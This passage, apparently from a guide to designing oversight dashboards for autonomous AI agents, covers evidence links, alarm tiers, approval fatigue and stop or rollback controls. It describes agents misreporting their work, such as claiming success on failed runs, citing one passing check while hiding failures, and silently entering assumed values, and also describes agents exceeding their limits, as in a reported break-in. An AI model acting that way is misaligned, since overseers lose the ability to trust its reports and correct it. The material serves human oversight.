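The context in the last step can change what a number means. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, give the example of a chatbot that analyzes visits to an online shop. It reports that 31.3% of users abandon their sessions between filling a cart and checking out. In their design, pointing at the number opens the calculation. Of all mobile visitors from South Africa, 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Among those who put something in a cart, the share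 who left before checkout is 31.3/67.3, or about 47%. Without the calculation, many readers would take 31.3% to be that second share.

### How recent systems make the link

One approach is to have the agent record its evidence as it writes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model that answers questions about images with tools such as text recognition and web search. Alongside each sentence, the model names the tool call it relied on, copies out the evidence, and labels the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A verifier then asks whether the call exists, whether the evidence came from it, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the way the label indicates. Each answer is 0 or 1, and the verifier multiplies them:

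valid = call exists × evidence is authentic × relation holds

An item with even one zero is invalid, and if an answer contains any invalid item, the model gets no training reward for that answer. On the 2,550 test questions, this training raised the share of answers with fully valid records from 77.5% to 93.6%, as judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, only 78.2% of the answers were correct. If both percentages cover the same questions, at least 15.4% of the answers (93.6 − 78.2) had faultless citations but were still wrong. Yu and colleagues warn that users may trust such records too much.

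*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) adds links to evidence after an agent has finished working on websites. A model reads the question, the answer and the log, then selects the pages that the answer depended on. The software reopens each page, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. In one example, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there, with the other filters still in place.

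To test the software alone, Zhang and colleagues labeled 96 recorded runs by hand. The agents had visited 497 pages, of which 211 contained evidence. HANSEL selected 227 pages, of which about 182 contained evidence and 45 did not, and it missed about 29 pages that did (80.2% precision, 86.3% recall). Of the 532 passages it highlighted, 84% were valid. Some of the invalid passages did not appear on the page, because the model had presented its own reasoning as page content.

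HANSEL shows live pages, which are easy to explore but less reliable as records of the run. If a price has since changed, the user sees the new price. A dashboard for overnight work should therefore also save a copy of what the agent saw.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) turns a session into a graph. Ordinary code first extracts the messages, commands, outputs and file changes. A model then groups these into steps and adds labeled connections, such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports", so a reader can trace a claim back to the original entries. Kim and colleagues state that only the extracted records are deterministic and that the model's connections can be wrong.

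The paper demonstrates the system on two sessions. In one, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points on a route, patched the function and ran another test. Its final status mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behavior. The example is persuasive about what a link can add, but the paper gives no figures on how often the links are correct and reports no tests with users.

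*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own entry in the record. The entry stores the evidence, the field it came from, the extracted value and the comparison. In one example, a draft gives a result as 87.4 but the metrics table has 84.7, so the checker records a failure along with its own version number. A later checker can record a different verdict, but it can't overwrite the earlier one.

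Yin and colleagues also require a sign that an event took place even when its private data is hidden, since otherwise a reviewer can't tell private evidence from missing evidence. A billing dashboard needs this rule if it hides customers' details. The proposal has not been evaluated yet, though they suggest measuring how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without such records.

### What people did with the links

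In the user test of HANSEL, 14 people judged eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, and submitted a corrected answer if they found a fault. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace.

When people ended up with the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary interface. They finished half of these tasks without leaving HANSEL, compared with 5% for the ordinary interface. Making checking easier did not clearly make it more accurate. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference well within chance.

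Participants' confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, then accepted its answer without considering whether those steps were right. The requirements-and-assumptions interface described earlier also raised people's confidence when they missed an error.

The two experiments by Law and colleagues, each with 90 people, are more encouraging. Participants saw claims about website visits, presented with either no explanation, program code, or links to the calculation. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with links than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated those as less accurate with links than with code or no explanation. But rating a claim as doubtful is easier than rejecting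 it when there is work to finish.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers to edit text that a model had written about scientific papers. Their interface marked claims that the papers didn't support, as well as claims in the papers that the model had left out. The researchers trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and a cluttered interface.

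*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of support for an AI answer: the full document, retrieved passages, and support written by a model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among them. This is weak evidence that short passages are safe, because a person who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

### When checking is worth the time

People check a statement when checking costs less than the error they expect to avoid:

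c < q × d × L

Here c is the effort the check takes, q is the operator's estimate of the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and L is the harm from missing the error.

Suppose that opening a link takes 15 seconds, or 25 cents at $60 an hour, and that finding the same entry without a link takes five minutes, or $5. If a check reveals half of all errors and each missed error leads to a $200 rerun, opening the link is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.25%, but searching is worthwhile only when it is above 5%. An operator who puts the chance at 1% will open the link but won't search the log.

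In the experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people made more use of explanations when the task was hard to do without them, and relied too much on the AI when the explanations were hard to understand. A larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. This matters for dashboards because operators spend their own time checking, while the company usually bears the loss from a missed error.

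The formula may also explain why links can help less than expected. HANSEL reduced c, but if its users' higher confidence meant a lower q, they had less reason to look closely. PaperTrail seems to have raised q but left c high. A team should make statements easy to check without making them look as if they have already been checked.

### Links that mislead

A statement can link to a real check that does not support it. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdict labels were correct, but eleven responses claimed more than the evidence supported and another sixteen misreported facts. The evidence may also be incomplete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested a monitor that compares an agent's statements with its tools' output. The monitor largely missed fabrications based on truncated data, because they were consistent with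 what the agent had received.

To fix this, the dashboard should show what the check covered, such as "row counts only", next to the link, and add a warning if the output was cut short. The description should come from the check's code instead of the digest. Four extra words add one second of reading time per line.

Operators can come to rely on green check marks and stop reading the statements beside them. The dashboard can instead print the value from the record, such as "log: 47,788 rows", and mark only claims that are contradicted or unverified. Each line then takes about a second longer to read, and operators can no longer see at a glance that everything is fine. This design is also untested, and operators may learn to skip the values too.

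An agent that chooses its own evidence can cite the ninth run of a check, which passed, and leave out the eight that failed. A verifier like the one in TRACER would accept the citation because the ninth run is real. Separate software should therefore collect every run of the same check and show the history, as in "failed 8 times, then passed". An operator can read a clean history in a second but may need several minutes to investigate a bad one. Some of what the software collects will be irrelevant, as were about a fifth of the pages that HANSEL selected.

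If a summary omits an event, the operator has no link to click. The only way to find the event is to list the log entries that no statement refers to. The system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* can do this because it issues exactly one receipt per call. But agents' reports mention so few of their actions that this list would be nearly as long as the log. For a billing digest with six linked entries, the list would contain the other 614 log entries.

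Software can group those entries by type and put failures and changed values first. Twelve groups of eight words each take 24 seconds to read, almost as long as the first screen does, so the list belongs one level below it. Any group that contains an assumption or a failure still needs its own line on the first screen.

### Four linked billing statements

The bad digest of the billing night shows which problems links can and can't fix. Suppose the agent checked each of its 300 batches by comparing the number of rows it sent with the number that arrived.

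| Statement | Kind | Printed beside the link | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Standardized missing fields." | Action | Log: currency changed from blank to USD in 1,300 records | Supported |
| "Successfully copied the records to the new database." | Outcome | Old database: 48,000. New database: 47,788. | Contradicted |
| "All checks pass." | Outcome | Row counts only. 299 batches passed, 1 passed on second try. | Supported |
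| "The new database is ready for the switch." | Outcome | No check of readiness found | Unverified |

The statement about copying fails its check. Its link opens two counts that the dashboard's own software made after the last batch. The agent's count checks could not have caught the 212 missing records, because the agent skipped them and never sent them. An operator who opens "All checks pass" sees the failed batch first, then the second copy and the passing check.

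The most dangerous line, "Standardized missing fields", is supported by evidence. If the digest showed only a green mark next to it, the operator would have more reason to approve the switch than with no link at all. Printing the value lets the operator see the dollars and adds about two and a half seconds of reading. It doesn't show that nobody asked for dollars, so the digest still needs to include the agent's answer to a direct question about what it assumed.

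The software can't verify "ready" until the team defines it. If "ready" means that every record has arrived and every currency comes from a customer's account or invoice, the software can test both conditions, and the state changes from unverified to contradicted.

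## Deciding what interrupts the operator

At 3:40 a.m., the billing agent asked for permission to switch live traffic, and the operator read the request in the morning. A phone call would have gained nothing, because the old database was still handling the bills and the agent could wait. Other overnight events might justify a call, and the team has to decide which ones before the run starts, since nobody will be awake to sort them.

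### Three tiers

An event can interrupt the operator now, appear in the next digest, or stay in the log. Three questions settle which:

1. Does a person have to decide something?
2. By when?
3. What happens if no decision comes?

An event stays in the log if no decision depends on it. It goes into the digest if the decision can wait until the operator next looks at the screen. It interrupts the operator only if waiting that long would do damage. The table applies these rules to the billing night and adds one new event, the failing payments.

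| Event | Decision | By when | If nobody answers | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A batch copies normally | None | – | Nothing | Log |
| A count check fails, then passes | Whether to trust the batch | Before the switch | The agent carries on copying | Digest |
| 1,300 records have no currency | What to enter | Before the switch | The agent leaves the field blank | Digest |
| The agent asks to switch live traffic | Approve or refuse | No deadline | The agent waits | Digest |
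| Copying slows the old database, and customers' payments start to fail | Pause the copying or let it finish | Within minutes | More payments fail | Interrupt |

On the actual night, the agent entered dollars instead of leaving the field blank. If the team had asked the third question in advance, it would have had to decide what the agent should do with a blank field when nobody answers. Asking it can also remove the one interruption in the table. If the software automatically pauses the copying when payments fail, the operator can sleep and read about it in the morning.

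An item can also move up a tier while it waits. Suppose the company allows the switch only between 9:00 and 10:00. A request that can wait at 3:40 becomes urgent by 9:30. The software should therefore set a time to call the operator about each waiting item, and a second person to call if the operator doesn't answer.

Some events are uncertain, such as a rise in failed payments that may be an ordinary fluctuation. A rough rule is to interrupt when

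p × r × t > k

where p is the chance that the problem is real, r is the loss per hour, t is the time until the operator would see the item anyway, and k is the cost of the interruption. If failed payments would cost $300 an hour, the chance that they are real is 20%, and the operator will next look in five hours, waiting costs $300 on average. That justifies waking someone at a cost of, say, $75. At 8:45, with the operator due at 9:00, the same event costs $15 and can wait.

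Estimating k is hard because a false call does more than disturb the operator's sleep. It also makes the operator a little less likely to take the next call seriously, a problem long familiar in process plants.

### What counts as an alarm

Plant designers mostly work from two documents: the American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, was published in November 2024. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also recognizes the standard BS EN 62682 as good practice.

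The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) combines the first two documents into one definition. An alarm is a signal, typically a sound with a flashing light and a message, that alerts the operator to a problem requiring them to act. By this definition, "half the records copied" can't be an alarm, because it isn't a problem. A failed check that the agent will retry doesn't qualify either, because the operator has nothing to do.

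EEMUA 191 is stricter. As the control-system maker ABB explains it, every alarm should have a response that the plant has defined in advance. A dashboard team can apply the same rule by writing down what the operator should do about each top-tier event and moving any event without a response to the digest.

A pump can fail in fairly few ways, but an agent with a command line can do things nobody anticipated, so its alarms are harder to define in advance. A dashboard therefore needs at least one general alarm for any action the team has not permitted, with a general response such as pausing the run and reading the last ten log entries.

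The rate guidelines are stricter than many people expect. According to ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Emerson, another maker of control systems, gives a table of typical targets that is slightly looser:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Take action above |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Fewer than 288 | 432 |
| Alarms per ten minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | 3 |
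| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under 1% | 5% |
| Share of alarms marked high priority | About 5% | 15% |

Many plants start far above these levels. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting the number of alarms by a factor of ten, and that plants struggle to do this without losing situation awareness. According to EEMUA, alarms accumulate because different people each add one for a part of the process that could go badly wrong, until the volume of alarms in a crisis is itself a cause of failure.

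These targets are for people whose whole job is watching a console. An operator who supervises agents between meetings can handle fewer interruptions, and one who is asleep should get almost none.

### Alarm floods

An average alarm rate hides the worst moments, because one fault can set off many alarms at once. In IChemE's example, a flood starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A dashboard that changes its layout during a flood benefits from having two thresholds, because with a single threshold at ten, the layout would switch back and forth whenever the rate hovered around ten.

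The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. The regulator's summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several failures that made one another worse. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The control panel's graphics gave the operators no proper overview of the process. Excessive alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

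Fewer alarms would not have corrected the valve reading. But checking a suspect reading against others takes time and an overview, and the operators lacked both. An agent dashboard can easily reproduce these conditions. If a database goes down, every agent that uses it may report errors, retry and report again, while the only panel that would show the cause still lists the database as healthy.

Operators can also start ignoring alarms when there is no alarm flood. On September 25, 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, according to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group focused on human performance. The plant produced 300 to 400 alarms a day. During one incident, it produced 8,500 at a rate of 12 a minute, which works out to nearly 12 hours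 of alarms.

The ordinary rate at that plant was above Emerson's target of 288 a day but below the action limit of 432, even if a single operator received every alarm. So a team can keep interruptions within the usual limit and still teach its operators to ignore them. HPOG says operators should not be burdened with alarms that are irrelevant, permanently displayed or activated very often. The share of interruptions after which the operator did something other than dismiss the message is a better measure than the daily total. If that share falls below about half (a threshold based on judgment, not a standard), the team should look at which events are lowering it.

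### Grouping and suppression

Plants reduce alarms mainly by combining related ones and by hiding those that carry no news. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a text from a website for control engineers, lists the common techniques. With agents in place of pumps, they look like this:

- **Grouping** turns 20 messages about a lost connection into one, "Billing database unreachable, 20 agents stopped."
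- **First-up** display marks the alarm that came first, which is often closest to the cause.
- **Eclipsing** hides a lesser alarm when a more serious one on the same measurement replaces it, so "$60 limit reached" removes "$50 spent".
- **Suppression** by condition hides alarms that the team expects in a certain state, such as errors from a server that is down for maintenance.
- **Shelving** lets the operator hide a particular alarm for a while.

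Grouping and eclipsing lose little information if the operator can open the group and see its members. Suppression is more dangerous because each rule is based on a guess that the signal has a harmless cause, and it will also hide the signal when the cause is harmful.

Suppose the billing team's software compares the row counts of the two databases every five minutes. The counts never match while a batch is moving, so the first night brings dozens of false alarms. The team suppresses the mismatch alarm between midnight and 4:00 a.m. The next night, the agent skips 212 records, which causes a mismatch at 2:00 a.m., but the alarm is suppressed. If the software raises the alarm only when a mismatch begins, the team gets no alarm at 4:00 either, because the mismatch began two hours earlier.

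Grouping can fail in a similar way. Say 19 agents lose access to the database because the server restarts, and the twentieth loses access because an administrator has revoked its password. The dashboard puts all 20 in one group. When the server comes back, the dashboard removes the whole group, including the agent that is still locked out.

A suppression rule should test for the cause, such as a batch moving, rather than the time of day when it usually happens. When the condition ends, the software should recheck every suppressed alarm and show those that are still true. A group of alarms should clear only when every alarm in it has cleared. Shelved alarms should return automatically after a set time, because the person who shelved them may have gone home. The screen should also show, in about four words, how many alarms it is hiding.

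Software that sorts events by their description will misplace some, so a lower tier always contains a few events that belong in a higher one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that reads a software tool's description and decides whether the tool can spend money, delete something, send a message and so on. With simulated rules that banned one category at a time, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Sending its low-confidence cases to the user reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools it held up from 4% to 7%. Most of the remaining misses were cases where the classifier was confident but wrong.

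### Approval requests

An approval request ought to be safer than an alarm because the agent stops and waits for an answer, so an operator who doesn't respond causes only a delay. The danger is that operators approve nearly every request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a person who reads every word would approve the same share, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

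An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%.

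In the published overlap between human and classifier decisions, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person approved. People blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so a routine human check after the classifier would have added almost nothing. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6% of the total.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying close attention to what one is approving.

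Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may well be more careful with their own files. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, a serious harmful action the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

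Many people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without prompting, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

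*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That works for a developer at the keyboard but not for someone whose agent runs while they sleep.

A team also can't count on operators to notice when they have stopped reading. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study based on interviews and observations with 12 people, found that users could describe times when their oversight had slipped but might not recognize it at the time. Software can catch some of these lapses. A 30-word request takes about seven and a half seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so an approval after two seconds means the operator did not read it. If most approvals are that fast, the requests no longer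 provide any protection, and the team should move them to a lower tier or give them to a classifier.

#### Fewer requests, or better ones

The obvious remedy is to ask the operator less often, but Yan's experiment suggests that some ways of doing this are risky. In the main part of the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the job they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

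People in the first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
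| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People who can choose a middle option for everything probably will, so a team that lets operators set the tiers themselves should expect nearly every event to become a request.

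The middle column gives reason to doubt approval fatigue, because people were no stricter about the remaining requests after screening cut them from 18 to 10. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, since the sharp drop in Anthropic's experiment came after 50. Some approvals were also not mistakes. In each group, between 84% and 100% of the people who had to decide let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. The third group also included people recruited later without random assignment, and the reason for its high approval rate is still unclear.

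A different approach is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, with 48 people and agents that operated live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how person and agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But those strategies did not help people as much with stopping or correcting a problematic action once it was visible. No strategy was best on participants' own ratings.

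The interviews point to a reason. People needed to recognize that a risky moment called for their judgment, as well as have a control available. Anthropic's figures fit this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because users often reject a plan to ask for a revision, but people evidently engage with a proposal they can understand.

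Here are two ways the billing agent could have asked about the currencies:

> Run `UPDATE billing SET currency='USD' WHERE currency IS NULL`?

> 1,300 customers have no currency on record. Should the agent enter US dollars for all of them? If it does, those who pay in other currencies will get wrong bills. If you don't answer, the agent will leave the field blank.

Both requests lead to the same command. An operator could approve the first as one more database update, while the second contains a question that only someone who knows the customers can answer. The second also states what happens if nobody replies, so the operator can safely put it off. The interruption itself has to include both the question and the result of not replying, even if the first screen explains the rest, because the operator may be reading it on a phone.

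### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose an operator has 20 agents that each make three requests an hour, and each request takes 90 seconds to read and answer. The operator then gets 60 requests every hour, which take 90 minutes to handle. If the operator receives only one request in four, the load falls to 15 requests and 22.5 minutes.

In the first arrangement, the operator can't keep up with the requests, but the failure isn't obvious. The operator answers 40 requests an hour, and agents sit idle while their requests wait, so 20 agents do the work of about 13. The operator also reaches the 50th request after an hour and a quarter. By their 50th request, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were blocking about one dangerous command in 20.

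Waiting grows much faster than workload. If requests arrive at random, every one takes the same time s, and the operator does nothing else, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the fraction of the operator's time that the requests take up.

| Requests per hour | Operator's time per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
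| 15 | 22.5 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 30 | 45 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 36 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 60 | 90 minutes | No stable value |

The 22.5-minute estimate is probably too low, because the software screens out easy requests and the 15 that remain will be harder than average. If each takes four minutes instead of 90 seconds, they fill the whole hour again. A team should measure how long people take over the requests that get through, rather than reuse the average from before the screening.

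#### Fan-out

Researchers who study robots have a measure for this limit. Olsen and Goodrich call the number of robots that one person can manage *fan-out*. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works usefully without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person spends on it each time:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

An agent that makes three requests an hour works alone for 18.5 minutes of each 20-minute cycle and needs the operator for the other 1.5. Its fan-out is 18.5/1.5 + 1, or 13.3, so about 12 other agents can work by themselves while one has the operator's attention.

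This assumes that the operator turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and colleagues corrected the formula for waiting time (WT), which arises when the operator is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that this one has stopped:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of three minutes, the fan-out of the same agents drops from 13.3 to 5.1. If only one request in four reaches the operator, each agent works alone for 78.5 minutes at a time. Fan-out is then 53 without waiting and 18 with a three-minute wait, so with that wait one operator still could not quite handle 20 agents.

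The correction has two weaknesses for this purpose. An agent's waiting time rises as the operator takes on more agents, so a figure measured with five agents will be too optimistic for 20. The formula also gives a minute of waiting the same weight as a minute of the operator's time. That may understate the harm when a drone is running low on fuel, but it overstates the harm for the billing agent, which waited from 3:40 until morning without causing any. A team can reasonably count only the waiting that does harm.

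If most requests can wait without harm, it is better to collect them than to deliver them one at a time. Fifteen requests an hour leave the operator 37.5 minutes for other work, but in gaps that average two and a half minutes. If the same requests arrive in one list on the hour, the operator gets the 37.5 minutes without interruption. Agents then wait half an hour on average before the operator starts on the list, so any request with a deadline before the next list still has to be delivered immediately.

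### A list sorted by need

An operator with many agents needs a list of them, and the order of the list matters more than the design of each row. Here is an invented list for someone who supervises the billing migration agent and 19 others.

| Agent | Why it is in this position |
|---|---|
| Refunds | Sends 400 refunds at 10:00 unless you stop it |
| Billing migration | Waiting for your approval since 3:40, no deadline |
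| Invoice archive | No update for 40 minutes, usually every 5 |
| Tax report | Nobody has opened one of its runs for 26 days |
| 16 others | No decision needed, latest independent check passed |

Agents with a deadline come first. For the rest, the operator loses least by dividing each request's cost per minute of delay by the minutes needed to answer it, and starting with the highest result. Suppose one agent loses $4 a minute while it waits and needs four minutes of attention, and another loses $2 a minute and needs one. Answering the $4 agent first costs $8, because the other waits four minutes. Answering the $2 agent first costs only $4, because the other waits one minute.

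The list should keep its order while the operator is reading it, and move rows only when the operator returns to it or asks for an update. Otherwise, an urgent item that arrives just before the operator clicks can push a different approve button under the cursor.

Such a list works for 20 agents, but some systems are now too large for it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person spending five seconds on each would need about 97 hours to read them all.

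#### Agents that never ask

Any list sorted by need will put agents that report no problems at the bottom, and many of the worst failures go unreported. *CURA* (2026), which proposes an outside alarm for agents that operate a computer, followed one such agent through 361 desktop tasks. The agent claimed success in 90% of its failed runs and never declared failure. The model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gave to each word it wrote, did not predict which runs would fail either. A dashboard that sorts agents by their own reports or confidence would therefore place most of the failed runs among those that need no attention.

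The billing agent would have been at the bottom of the list too while it filled in dollars, because it had asked for nothing.

Independent checks can catch some of these failures, and random checks can find the kinds that no check covers. The operator regularly opens a few runs that the software picked by chance from those with nothing wrong on the screen. If a share f of quiet runs contains a hidden fault, and a person who opens one finds the fault with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is

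1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose that 5% of quiet runs are faulty and a check of a faulty run finds the fault half the time. Five random checks a day, at ten minutes each, take 50 minutes and have a 12% chance of finding at least one fault. Over 20 working days, that chance rises to 92%. Random checks can therefore show that a type of agent has a recurring fault, but they do little to protect any particular run. For a job like the migration, where a single run can do $20,000 of damage, someone should check every run.

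Network security has used sampling for years. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen describe how the industry began recording only a fraction of traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000, and watching high-risk areas more closely. They recommend that companies do the same with agents, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets more scrutiny than one summarizing meeting notes. This is sensible as long as every agent gets some monitoring, because a company assigns risk levels according to the failures it expects, and an agent in the lowest tier can still have access to something important.

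The sample should include requests that a classifier or standing rule approved without asking anyone, since the operator would otherwise never see them. Whoever checks the sample should read the log and the dashboard's own counts before the agent's digest. Someone who has just read "Standardized missing fields" in the digest is more likely to pass over 1,300 entries of "USD" as routine.

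## Showing how to stop, undo or take over

The screen has to show what each way of stopping the agent will do before the operator chooses one. Halfway through the billing migration, for example, an operator opens the log, sees the agent filling in dollars and wants it to stop. Stopping could mean pausing, finishing the current batch first, or quitting in the middle of it. None of these would remove the dollars already entered in roughly 650 records.

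### Seven ways to step in

Some options in the table need a checkpoint, which is a saved state that a run can return to, such as the snapshot in the billing example.

| Option | What it leaves behind | Show before use | Show after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work so far. The agent keeps its place. | What keeps running or expires during the pause | Time of the pause, how to resume |
| Stop after the current step | All work so far, including the finished step. The run is over. | What the step does and how long it needs | The step's result, the work not yet done |
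| Stop at once | All work so far, and perhaps half a step | What could end up half-finished | How much of the step took effect |
| Undo one action | All other work, including anything built on that action | Which later work depends on it | Whether a check found the old value back in place |
| Return to a checkpoint | The saved state. Later work is gone, but its effects elsewhere remain. | The checkpoint's age, what the operator would lose, what it doesn't cover | What came back and what didn't |
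| Correct and continue | All work so far. The new instruction covers only what comes next. | Whether the agent will also redo earlier work | The revised plan, the first result under it |
| Take manual control | Whatever the operator does. The agent waits, and its information goes out of date. | Which systems the operator will control, which agents keep running | Who is in control, what the operator changed |

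Stopping at once and stopping after the current step can have different results when a step has several parts. A billing batch, for example, has about 160 records. If the agent stops at once after copying 90, the new database lacks the rest. The agent will never copy them if it later resumes with the next batch, and it may enter the first 90 twice if it repeats the batch. Many databases prevent this with transactions, which save either the whole batch or none of it. Without transactions, letting the step finish is better unless the step itself is doing the damage.

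Operators can easily misread "Correct and continue" as also fixing earlier work. If the operator tells the agent at 2:00 to leave missing currencies blank, the remaining batches will be right, but the 650 guesses already in the database will stay. The screen should prompt the operator to choose whether to clear those too.

### What a stop button doesn't reach

A refunds agent is due to send 400 refunds at 10:00. If the operator presses stop at 10:02, when 150 refunds have gone to the bank, the button prevents the other 250 but can't recall those already sent. If the agent had started a sub-agent to email the customers, the sub-agent may keep telling all 400 that their money is on its way, including the 250 whose refunds were stopped.

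Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that having a takeover button available does not prove that an operator has effective control. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can act in more places was stronger than the evidence that agents can recover from mistakes.

A stop command should go to every agent and queued job in the run, and the screen should show "stopping" until each one confirms. Then it can report the result:

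> 250 refunds were stopped before they were sent. The email agent has not confirmed that it has stopped, and it has written to 220 customers so far. You cannot undo the 150 refunds that are already with the bank.

How easily a team can produce such a report depends partly on how the agent acts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two sets of actions can look equally capable but differ greatly in how well people can audit them or roll them back. An agent that sends refunds through the bank's software interface can record a reference number for each one, but if it clicks through the bank's website, the log may contain little more than screen positions.

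### What a checkpoint can bring back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the agent's knowledge by deleting the latest part of its conversation, but it can only partly undo the agent's changes to the world. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from the conversation does not undo a file write or a request already sent.

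This can make restoring a checkpoint dangerous. If the operator returns the refunds agent to its state at 9:59, the agent has no memory of sending anything. It sends all 400 refunds, and 150 customers get their money twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several recent papers, mostly preprints, that demonstrate this kind of repetition. The bank's software may not catch the duplicates, because the restored agent can write a slightly different request that the server treats as new. The remedy is to keep a record of sent actions outside the checkpoint and have the software check it before sending anything again.

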